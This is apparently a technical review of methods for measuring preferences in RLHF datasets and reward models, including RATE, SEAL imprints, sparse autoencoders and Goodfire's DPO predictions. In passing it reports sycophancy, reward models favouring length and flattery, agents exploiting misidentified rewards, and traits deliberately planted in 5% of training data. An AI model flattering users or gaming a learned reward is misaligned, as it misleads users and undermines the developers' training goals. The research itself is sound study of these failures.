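Relevance seems to confound the −34 points for sustainability content in Community Alignment. In one pair that Movva and colleagues print, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or thrift shopping. In another, a beginner asks how to build a website, and the losing response begins with the environmental impact of web hosting. The prompt used to generate the responses probably contributed, since it asked for diverse values and so encouraged the model to bring them into answers that didn't need them.

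WIMHF can't control for relevance because its SAE never receives the user's prompt. However, it does find a related feature, answering directly with practical suggestions rather than reframing the question as an ethical or systemic critique, which has an effect of +36 points. The eco-friendly answers often reframe the question this way, so some of the −34 may reflect the same preference for direct answers.

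Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect of sustainability, which varies significantly with annotators' politics and country. If annotators objected only to irrelevant advice, people on the left and right should object about equally. But annotators wrote their own prompts, so the groups may also have seen different kinds of sustainability content. One annotator, explaining why a description of a Barcelona restaurant was the best response, mentioned its locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. This is only one comment, but it is consistent with the idea that annotators accept the subject when it is relevant. Estimating the effect separately for prompts where sustainability is relevant would be a better test.

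The second case is from LMArena, where the absence of sexual roleplay or descriptions has an effect of −14 points. Models often avoid sexual content by refusing, and LMArena voters strongly dislike refusals, so refusal could have explained the whole effect. Movva and colleagues added the refusal feature to the regression, and the preference persisted. They also removed every pair with an explicit refusal, and the effect did not change. They conclude that a dislike of refusals is not the only reason sexual content wins.

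This is better evidence than the length control alone, but it leaves other explanations open. A response can avoid a sexual request without explicitly refusing it, by changing the subject or staying vague. WIMHF finds a separate effect of −21 points on LMArena for cautious, noncommittal framing. Voters may also have preferred responses that followed their instructions, regardless of content. If sexual content appears mostly in answers to people who requested it, a preference for the content and a preference for following instructions would produce the same votes.

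The same dataset also has a feature described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, which sounds like nearly the reverse of the first one. Its effect is only +1 point, but it should be much larger if both descriptions are accurate. At least one description probably doesn't match what its feature detects, so the −14 is less certain than the two checks alone would suggest.

### Rewriting a response to change one feature

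Regression relies on the differences already in a dataset. An experiment can instead change one feature of a response and measure how the judgement changes. Studying annotators this way requires new annotations, because the original labels don't cover the edited text. A reward model can score the edited text immediately, which is why most work of this kind measures reward models.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It estimates the average treatment effect, which is the average change in a reward model's score if a response gained the feature and nothing else about it changed. The paper uses the term "naive estimator" for the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it. This difference does not isolate the feature's effect, because the two groups of responses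 can also differ in other ways, as they did in the constructed example about headings.

Asking a language model to change only the feature is better, but the model changes other things too. Reber and colleagues use GPT-4o, which corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. In one of their examples, a reward model gives a score of −7.6 to a film review that begins with a vowel and contains many typos. GPT-4o rewrites the review to begin with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The two-point increase comes from fixing the typos, but it looks like an effect of changing the first letter.

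RATE therefore rewrites twice:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the feature.
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that the feature is reversed.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result so that the feature is restored.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

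The second rewrite of the film review begins with a vowel again, but the typos are still gone. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is zero. The estimate compares the two rewrites, both by GPT-4o, and doesn't use the original response's score.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to tidy the text when it adds the feature as when it removes it. Second, the reward must be a sum of two parts, T for the feature together with everything that rewriting leaves alone, and S for the side changes. The difference between the two rewrites is then

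(T_with + S₂) − (T_without + S₁)

S₁ and S₂ come from side changes in the first and second rewrites. If they have the same average, they cancel over many responses, leaving T_with − T_without. With a single rewrite, only one term in the subtraction includes side changes, so they don't cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under these assumptions, but say the proof shows only that the approach can work in some situations.

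They tested RATE in cases where the true effect was nearly certain. In the first experiment, they estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed a reward model's score for IMDB film reviews. This effect should be zero. They then added increasing numbers of typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos increased, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

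In the second experiment, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length on its score. A classifier that detects positive reviews should hardly respond to length. They resampled the IMDB reviews so that the proportion of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change with the correlation.

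A third experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward model's score was unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers resampled the data. As resampling made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant.

On well-known reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the much-discussed "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. The developers of one of these models had set out to reduce length bias and other biases in an earlier model. RATE's estimates suggest that they reduced these biases less than it seemed and may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

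The conclusion about length depends on what the rewrites hold constant. The instruction was to change an answer's length and nothing else, so the rewrites mostly add or remove padding. A reward model could give no extra credit for padding and still score long answers higher because they usually contain more information. Whether that counts as a length bias again depends on whether the added information is treated as a confounder or a mediator. The rewrites measure only the effect of the change that the instruction describes.

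Some features are also hard to change by rewriting. In HH-RLHF, many responses are neutral questions with no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a question about folding clothes to the same size became a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites, and they use only datasets in which the feature is consistently well defined. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

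More recent methods try to improve the rewrites themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether a feature applies to the response and locates the relevant passage, so that the rewriting model is less likely to change the rest. In a test on 50 pairs, two language models scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how well it changed the feature and preserved everything else. One of them, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so the other judge's agreement is more useful evidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) keeps the side changes instead of cancelling them. It pools rewrites in both directions to learn what rewriting itself tends to change, and represents those changes separately from the named features.

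### Training on rewritten responses

Developers can also use rewrites to change what a reward model learns. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which adds two kinds of synthetic pairs to a preference dataset.

Crome trains a reward model on two kinds of response pairs. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that should decide the comparison, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of them, and the better version is labeled as preferred. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to each quality. For the second kind, Crome pairs two existing responses with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the label is a tie even if the responses differ in length or formatting. The training penalty is lowest when the reward model gives both the same score.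 Developers don't need to know in advance which superficial features the model might exploit.

RewardBench checks whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A nine-billion-parameter model that compares responses directly scored 87.8% when trained with Crome, against 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also trains on synthetic pairs. Crome's gains over RRM were about 12 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. In the Bradley–Terry version of the same model, however, Crome did about 3 points worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

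On reWordBench, which rewrites test items without changing their meaning, the nine-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall with Crome than with the baselines, and did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting. But it remained sensitive to superficial changes. With Crome, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

Crome depends on a language model to identify which qualities are legitimate. It treats length and formatting as spurious by definition, so if annotators really prefer headings, that preference counts as an error to remove. The theoretical analysis also assumes that good qualities never affect spurious ones, though Srivastava and colleagues give a counterexample in which an answer's length changes as it becomes clearer.

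*DynaCF* (2026) measures this kind of sensitivity for individual pairs, to counter reward models' reliance on superficial features. It rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, then records how much the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses changes and whether the preferred response still scores higher. It compares originals with rewrites, so unlike RATE, its measurements include any general effect of rewriting. A pair with no valid rewrite gets a sensitivity of zero, the same as a pair whose score gap never changes.

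### What annotators value and what models learn

Researchers disagree about whether a measure of preference strength has to be causal. Reber and colleagues argue that an effect that disappears under controlled rewriting misrepresents what the reward model rewards. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features causally affect annotators' choices, but that a model can learn a feature that isn't causal.

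The two positions concern different questions, one about causes and the other about prediction. If irrelevance explains the −34 points, they don't support the claim that annotators dislike environmentalism. The correlation is still enough to predict that a model trained on those labels will avoid the subject, provided that the model learns the correlation.

This depends partly on how long training lasts. The table shows results for a version of the earlier one-weight reward model that has two weights, one for headings and one for length. The model is trained with a learning rate of 1 on the constructed example, in which every pair differs on both features. The values are calculated, not taken from a published experiment.

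| Training | Headings | Length |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| After 4 steps | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| After 10 steps | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| After 20 steps | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Fully fitted | 0 | 0.85 |

The first training step is proportional to the raw effects of 24 and 40 points, so the model begins by rewarding headings even though nobody preferred them. It corrects this slowly because the evidence against headings comes from the 20% of pairs in which the response with headings is shorter. Stopping training early leaves some of the false preference in place, and so does a penalty on large weights, however long training lasts. The raw effect therefore better predicts what the model learns early in training, and the effect from a joint regression better predicts what it learns later. If the two features always occurred together, the data would contain nothing to correct the model.

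A false preference can go unnoticed on held-out pairs because they contain the same correlations as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward functions on about 52,000 preferences. The reward functions were highly accurate on test pairs, but agents that optimised them did very poorly by the true reward. Those agents' behaviour still consistently received higher learned rewards than the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward. Optimisation can break a correlation that held in the data. For example, a language model that earns reward for headings can add them to short answers, where they never accompanied anything annotators wanted.

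The right fix also depends on the cause. Swapping labels made sense for LMArena's refusals because voters did choose the unsafe answers and the developers wanted the opposite. But swapping them on the sustainability pairs would teach a model to recommend thrift shops to people who asked about evening wear. Movva and colleagues suggest sampling new responses that protect against the unwanted association. That could mean adding prompts where sustainability matters, so that a model can learn from the labels when to raise it.

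## Measuring how strongly a reward model holds a preference

Measurements on a dataset can suggest what a reward model will learn from it, but they can't confirm that the model learned it. A reward model may amplify a weak preference in the labels, miss one, or learn the opposite. Its scores also depend on the language model it started from, any preference data it was trained on earlier, and how long it was trained. A developer therefore needs to measure preferences directly in the reward model's scores.

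### Feature imprint

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measure a reward model's preferences by regressing its scores on features of the responses. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are the qualities the dataset was meant to teach. The rest, such as eloquence and refusal, are things a model might pick up by accident. The regression is

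r = α_i + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here r is the score of a response in pair i, and each x is usually 1 if the response has a feature and 0 if not. The constant α_i is the same for both responses in a pair, so it accounts for anything the prompt adds to both scores. Each β is a feature imprint, which is how many points higher a response scores with the feature than without it when the other labelled features are held constant. The researchers drop features with a variance inflation factor above 5.

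With two responses per pair, this is equivalent to regressing the gap between their scores on the differences in their features.

*SEAL* (Revel and colleagues, 2024 preprint) compares two reward models from OpenAssistant. The first was trained on three datasets of web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. The appendices give the shares of chosen and of rejected responses that have each feature. The difference between these shares is the frequency-weighted effect in the labels, p × Δ, shown here in percentage points.

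| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | p × Δ | Imprint before HH-RLHF | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | +4.7 | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | +7.9 | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | +5.8 | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | +7.5 | +0.23 | −0.38 |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.0 | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Presents itself as human or conscious | 4.1% | 3.0% | +1.1 | −0.92 | −0.61 |

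The imprints rank quite differently from the effects in the labels. Helpfulness has the largest frequency-weighted effect in the labels, but harmlessness has the largest imprint after training. Refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected responses, yet the second model rewards them. Coherence is more common among chosen responses, but its imprint is negative.

This doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong preferences, because the imprints hold other features constant and the shares don't. Coherent answers are often helpful too, but once helpfulness has its own term, the imprint of coherence measures only what coherence adds among equally helpful answers.

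A refusal's net effect on the score depends on the request. A response that refuses a harmless question instead of answering it helpfully gains 0.61 points for refusing and loses 1.08 for being unhelpful, a net loss of 0.47. One that refuses a harmful request instead of fulfilling it also gains 2.09 for harmlessness, a net gain of 1.62. For the first reward model, the totals are −0.91 for the harmless question and −1.75 for the harmful request. The labels could favour one kind of refusal and oppose the other, which would leave no difference in the raw shares. Fitting the same joint regression to the labels would give a fairer comparison.

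The imprints also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. On a 1% sample, labels from two smaller open models largely matched its labels for harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less for helpfulness. For eloquence and sentiment, some of the correlations between the models' labels were close to zero. The fall in the eloquence imprint may therefore apply only to what GPT-4 Turbo labels as eloquent. The standard errors, which are below 0.02 for all the imprints in the table, don't include this uncertainty.

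### Where the model disagrees with the labels

The second model scored the preferred response higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 57% for the first. The second model's scores therefore conflicted with the human label on 26% of the pairs in a dataset it had trained on. The paper's abstract links this figure to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's judgments differed from people's, but the calculation covers all pairs.

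| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed before, agreed after | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% | 47% |

Revel and colleagues derived GPT-4 Turbo's preference between two responses from its own labels, putting helpfulness first and harmlessness second. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo labeled the two responses the same on both features, so this method gave no preference. The agreement rates can cover only the other 27%.

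When the reward model disagreed with annotators both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models apply a similar standard of helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes differs from the annotators'. Some labels may also be mistakes, and even a model that had learned the real preference perfectly would disagree with those.

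Training on a dataset can make a model worse on some of that dataset's examples, as it did for the 8% of pairs that went from agreement to disagreement. Disagreement was more likely when the rejected response was harmless, eloquent or a refusal, and when the chosen response contained an insult or private information. A model would be expected to show this pattern if it applied general preferences to pairs that are exceptions to them.

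The researchers also tested whether superficial rewording affects agreement with the human labels. They instructed a language model to change the vocabulary and grammar of a random 1% of the dataset while keeping the meaning. Agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they examined, only sentiment was significantly associated with new disagreements. If the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by a little over 10%.

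Both reward models are old and small, with 435 million parameters each, so their imprints are poor evidence about current reward models. The same regression works on any model that produces a score.

### Putting two reward models on one scale

An imprint is measured in points on the reward model's own scale. Suppose reward model B always gives three times the score of reward model A. The two rank every pair of responses the same way, but B's imprints are three times as large. Real models can differ in scale like this because longer training or weaker regularization tends to widen the gaps between scores.

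A change of sign doesn't depend on the scale, so we can safely say that the second OpenAssistant model rewards harmlessness and the first penalises it. The 42% fall in the eloquence imprint is less certain because it could partly reflect a difference in scale. Scores range from −6.9 to 7.1 (14.0 points) in the first model and from −8.5 to 6.2 (14.7 points) in the second. Dividing each imprint by its model's range gives a similar fall of 45%, but a range depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

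The standard deviation is a better measure of spread, and it should be calculated from the score gaps within pairs, because score differences between prompts don't reflect preferences. Suppose headings have an imprint of 0.5 in model A, where the gap has a standard deviation of 1, and an imprint of 1.5 in model B, where the gap has a standard deviation of 4. Dividing the imprint by the standard deviation gives 0.5 for A and about 0.38 for B. Model B therefore has the weaker preference for headings relative to everything else it rewards, even though its imprint is larger.

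That is also the method's weakness. If model B later developed a strong preference about tone, its score gaps would widen and the standardized imprint of headings would shrink, even if it rewarded headings just as much as before.

The other remedy is to convert score gaps into predicted win rates with the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses differ only on one feature, the response that has it wins with probability σ(β), and the predicted win-rate effect is

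σ(β) − σ(−β) = 2σ(β) − 1

| Feature | Before HH-RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −40 points | +78 points |
| Eloquent | +60 | +38 |
| Refusal | −6 | +30 |

These numbers are in the same unit as the win-rate effects measured on labels, but they are correct only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If responses given a 90% chance of winning win only 75% of the time, the effects are too large. A developer can correct this by dividing all scores by a constant chosen to make the predictions fit held-out labels. With a constant of 2, the effect of harmlessness after training would fall from 78 to 48 points.

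The size of the calibrated effects also depends on the choice of held-out labels. The first OpenAssistant model agreed with only 57% of the HH-RLHF labels, so calibrating it on that dataset would probably shrink all its effects considerably.

The formula also assumes that the two responses are otherwise equal, which is rare in real pairs. If other features give one response a two-point lead in reward, eloquence changes its predicted win rate by about 18 percentage points instead of 38. To get a number comparable with an effect from a preference dataset, a researcher would average the change over real pairs, as WIMHF does.

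### Weighting an imprint by prevalence

Multiplying the predicted win-rate effect by prevalence gives the reward model's version of the frequency-weighted effect:

p × (2σ(β) − 1)

The preprint's shares of chosen and rejected responses don't determine p. If the responses in each pair were independent, 15% of pairs would differ on harmlessness and 42% on eloquence. The weighted effects after training would then be about 12 points for harmlessness and 16 for eloquence, which reverses their order.

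Assuming independence probably makes both prevalence estimates too high. It would also imply that 39% of pairs differ on helpfulness, but at most 27% can, because GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness both match in the other 73%. The two weighted effects keep the same order if both prevalence estimates shrink by a similar factor.

The researcher must also choose which pairs to count. Suppose 15% of training pairs differ on harmlessness. When a modern language model generates the pairs, 1% differ on harmlessness if users ask everyday questions and 40% if users try to provoke it. With the same 78-point effect, the weighted effect is 12 points on the training data, 0.8 on everyday questions and 31 on the provocations. The first number helps explain how the reward model learned the preference. The other two measure how much the preference affects the reward model's choices in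 each setting.

Prevalence can also change while the reward model is in use. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the share of a language model's answers that use headings from 10% to 50% and then to 99%. If answers to the same prompt are independent, prevalence rises from 18% to 50% and then falls to 2%. At that point the frequency-weighted effect is close to zero, even though removing the headings from an answer would lower its reward as much as before.

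### Comparing training data with a reward model's choices

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compare preferences in the Skywork collection of preference pairs with those of four reward models trained on it, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. They look at five features of responses: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

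For each feature, the researchers used RATE's double rewrites to create 100 test pairs, in which one version has more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human preference. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required technical knowledge.

The main measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. On average, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

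To measure preferences in the training data, the researchers took 2,500 Skywork pairs and, for each feature, looked at those in which only one response had it. The structured response was preferred in 65.5% of such pairs, and the response with jargon in 54.4%.

Skew counts only which version scores higher, not by how much, so the increase from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward model does not show that training amplified the preference for structure. A reward model that learned that structured responses win exactly 65.5% of the time would score a structured response 0.64 points above an otherwise identical unstructured one. The structured version would then score higher in every such test pair, and skew would be 100% without any amplification. Averaging the predicted win probabilities would avoid this problem.

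The structure result is also uncertain because the appendix's prompt for having GPT-4o remove structure contains instructions to remove agreeable language instead. This may only be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the two versions may not have differed as intended.

The reward models' skew of 47.5% for jargon means that they slightly disfavoured it on balance, a win-rate effect of −5 points. They look biased towards it only because people disliked it much more (−58 points). Length is a clearer case, because the models favoured it (+20 points) while people disfavoured it (−33 points). Random mistakes by the judges would move the human figure towards zero but couldn't change its sign.

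The human figures are uncertain by up to about 10 points, since each is based on about 90 pairs after removing ties. Different people labelled the training data, so a gap between the judges and the models could come from the labellers' different tastes as well as from faulty learning.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlate the features with choices on the test pairs. The average correlation is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people mildly avoided these features while the model favoured them. That difference in direction matters more than the difference in size, which the paper describes as the features being nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

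Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The researchers also changed the data to test whether it caused the preferences, which comparing the data with the models can't establish. For each feature, they created 500 to 1,000 pairs in which the rejected response was rewritten to have the feature. Skew fell for every feature after fine-tuning on these pairs, with some ordinary pairs added for structure and jargon.

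| Feature | Change in skew (points) | 95% interval | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to +0.2 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to +6.9 | +3.8 |

Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement with people fell by a statistically clear amount only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the models already chose the version with more of the feature about as often as people did, or less often, so pushing them to choose it even less was unlikely to help. A developer therefore needs a target for the strength of a preference as well as a measurement of it.

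### Reading preferences inside the model

The methods so far treat the reward model as a closed box. A researcher can also train an SAE on the activations of one of its layers and measure what each feature does to the score. This takes four steps:

1. Run the reward model on a response and record its score.
2. Set one SAE feature's activation to zero and leave the others unchanged.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations.
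4. Subtract the new score from the original one.

If removing the feature raises the score, the feature was lowering it. This result applies only to that response, because later layers may combine the feature with others. Removing two features together can therefore change the score by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, applies SAEs to fine-tuned language models instead of reward models.

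Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the calculation simpler by building the SAE into the reward model. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model and discards the later layers. An SAE, which they first train on general text, converts the activations at the final token into features. The score is a weighted sum of these features:

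r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here z is a feature's activation and w is a weight learned from preference pairs. Removing feature i from the sum lowers the score by exactly z_i w_i, or raises it if w_i is negative. For example, a feature that GPT-4o describes as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877. If its activation were 500, it would lower the score by about 0.44. In an otherwise equal pair, that would reduce the response's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 39%.

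The weight alone does not measure strength, because a feature with a small weight can matter more than one with a large weight if its activations are larger. The average size of z_i w_i over a set of responses accounts for both the size of the activations and how often the feature is active, so it is closer to a frequency-weighted effect. To measure the effect on choices, a researcher would average the difference in z_i w_i between the two responses in each pair.

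Removing a feature from the sum also differs from removing it from the text. SARM keeps only the largest activations, so if a rewrite removes one feature, another can take its place. The rewrite may also change other activations.

The feature descriptions are another source of error. SARM gives a positive weight to a feature described as ethical considerations. One of the three examples that Zhang, Shi and colleagues print for that feature is a standard offer to answer further questions, so part of the apparent preference for ethics could be a preference for polite endings.

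To test whether the weights control the model's preferences, the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Their graph shows that scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose visibly, while the distribution for all other responses hardly changed, but they don't give the size of the shift. The other responses include both rejected responses to safety prompts and responses to every other kind of prompt. If the rejected safety responses gained as much as the preferred ones, the distribution for this larger group might not visibly change, and the model would be no better at choosing between them.

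The readable design doesn't seem to make the model less accurate. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Llama model of about 7.5 billion parameters trained on the same Skywork data. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

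## Whether the scores predict what training changes

Developers measure the preferences in a dataset mainly to find out what a model will learn from it, so a good strength score should predict how training changes behaviour. Researchers can test this by training on the data and checking whether the features with the largest scores change the most. They can also edit the pairs that show a feature, retrain, and check whether behaviour shifts in the direction the score predicted.

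### Predicted and observed changes on Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues compared predictions with results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on Dolci's example answers and trained an SAE on its activations. From Dolci's preference pairs, they calculated how far each cluster of SAE features leaned towards the chosen responses. They then trained the model on those pairs with DPO and measured how each cluster's activity changed between answers to Dolci prompts sampled before and after DPO.

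Clusters that leaned towards chosen responses tended to become more active. A straight line fitted to the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9).

The researchers formed the clusters by linking features that tend to be active in the same texts and keeping the strongest 1% of links. An algorithm then looked for groups of features with many links among them, and the researchers dropped groups with fewer than four features. The paper describes the predicted quantity as the signed difference between chosen and rejected responses for each cluster. The R² therefore seems to test averages over the whole dataset, which are close to frequency-weighted effects, and not the disparities between topics that the Dolci viewer ranks. One would expect a good fit if the first step of training is proportional to p × Δ.

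Their second analysis groups prompt features that are active on the same prompts, and groups response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each group of prompt features, it selects the prompts that express the group most strongly and compares their response differences with those in the rest of the data. The resulting predictions fitted less well than those from the first analysis, with an R² of 0.58 (a correlation of about 0.76). The researchers expected this because many prompt groups are too small to change the model noticeably.

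An R² of 0.9 is a strong result, but it measures how well the scores predict the pattern of changes across clusters, not the size of those changes. It would be the same if every observed change were ten times as large, so a developer can't use it to predict how often the trained model will refuse or use headings. A few clusters can also dominate R². If 5 clusters out of 100 changed 20 times as much as the others, exactly as predicted, R² would be about 0.9 even if the predictions for the other 95 were worthless.

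Length could also account for part of the fit. If chosen responses are longer and DPO makes the model write longer answers, many clusters will become more active together. Comparing the result with a prediction from length alone would show how much the features add.

The predicted and observed changes are also both measured with the SAE, so they can agree perfectly even when a cluster's description is wrong. For example, the description might say "gives safety advice" when the features really detect polite endings. The R² therefore supports predictions about SAE activity, but it doesn't test the descriptions that a language model wrote and that developers read in the viewer.

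The paper's main text describes an SAE trained on the model's layer 24, but its appendix describes one trained on layer 20 with a different mixture of text. Anyone trying to reproduce the figure would also need to find out which one was used.

Goodfire presents the result more broadly, as the ability to predict which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress. Independent checks matter because the company is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers. Ai2, the institute that made Dolci, published an account of the work, *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026), which repeats the company's results and quotes its researchers but does not replicate the experiment. Other groups could replicate it, since the data and training recipes are public.

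Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, used a different evaluation and separately found that Olmo 3 became less safe during DPO. Their finding gives the safety prediction some outside support, but it doesn't test the R² of 0.9.

### Changes that an overall evaluation misses

Bhalla and colleagues also tested predictions about particular behaviours. Compliance with harmful requests increased in all four models they trained with DPO, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused harmless requests less often, so they seem to have become less likely to refuse requests in general, including those they should refuse.

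Sycophancy was harder to detect. Goodfire's researchers expected DPO to increase it overall, but their evaluations showed little change. The prompt-based analysis had found a narrow exception. When users presented nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics, the model answered neutrally and factually before DPO but praised them afterward.

A change like this is easy to miss in an average over many kinds of prompts. If 2 of an evaluation's 1,000 prompts were about pseudo-profound physics, and the model began to flatter the user on both, the overall rate of flattery would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. A ranking by frequency-weighted effect over the whole dataset can miss such changes for the same reason, so the researchers look at prompt groups separately.

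The neutral overall result also fit the data. Few clearly sycophantic pairs turned up outside the physics group, even in a search with a separate detector. The model had also scored high on general sycophancy tests before DPO, so the preference data were not the main source of the behaviour.

Three other behaviours from the prompt-based analysis also increased after DPO: writing questionable fan fiction, adding links to answers on sensitive subjects, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. These tests show that the method can find changes nobody had thought to look for. But the researchers picked the behaviours from high-scoring predictions, and based the new prompts for the physics and fan-fiction tests on the same groups of training prompts. A few selected successes can't show what share of the viewer's warnings come true, which a developer who sees a new warning would want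 to know.

Finding a behaviour in the data also doesn't guarantee that a developer can remove it by editing the pairs. The best intervention produced no statistically significant reduction in the physics, fan-fiction or benchmark behaviours. After the researchers removed pairs that matched relevant text patterns, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write questionable fan fiction, such as stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before DPO. They suggest that the remaining fan-fiction pairs may have amplified what the model had already learned from those examples.

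The predictions for separate features aren't independent either. In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables one at a time. Most methods also reduced the other kinds of formatting. SAE features had fewer side effects than the other detectors but reduced formatting less overall. Even if a score correctly predicts that bold text will increase, it can't by itself predict what else will change when a developer removes the preference for bold text.

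### Traits planted in 5% of the data

With real data, nobody knows in advance everything a model should learn. Bhalla and colleagues therefore planted five traits in separate copies of the training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into answers. For about 5% of the preference prompts, they replaced both responses so that the chosen one had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They also rewrote about 5% of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

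If no other pairs differ on the trait, its prevalence is 5% and its win-rate effect is 100 points, which gives a frequency-weighted effect of 5 points. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a suite of standard tests, though nothing in the tests called for them. A frequency-weighted effect of 5 points can therefore accompany a much larger change in behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much of that change came from the preference pairs, because the example answers taught the same habit.

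The researchers changed the example answers because DPO alone, at their usual settings, was not enough to teach some traits that hardly ever appeared in the original model's answers. DPO could have taught them with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, but general performance would have suffered. The same preference pairs, with the same effect and prevalence, can therefore have very different results depending on what the model already does.

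The researchers then tried four ways to suppress each trait:

- They added an instruction that asked for the trait to the training prompts, so that the model could attribute the trait to the instruction. They removed the instruction afterwards.
- They shifted the model's activations towards the trait during training, which reduces the need for the weights to change.
- They subtracted a score for the trait from the reward.
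- They removed the words that expressed it.

All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, although removing words worked less well for traits spread over a whole answer, such as formality.

Goodfire says this validated the method because the company could both find the goblins and remove their effects. The experiment in the paper mainly tests removal, because the researchers already knew each trait and built its detector from a separate set of answers, some with the trait and some without. A test of discovery would give the altered dataset to people who didn't know what had changed and ask them to find the trait.

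### Swapping and removing pairs

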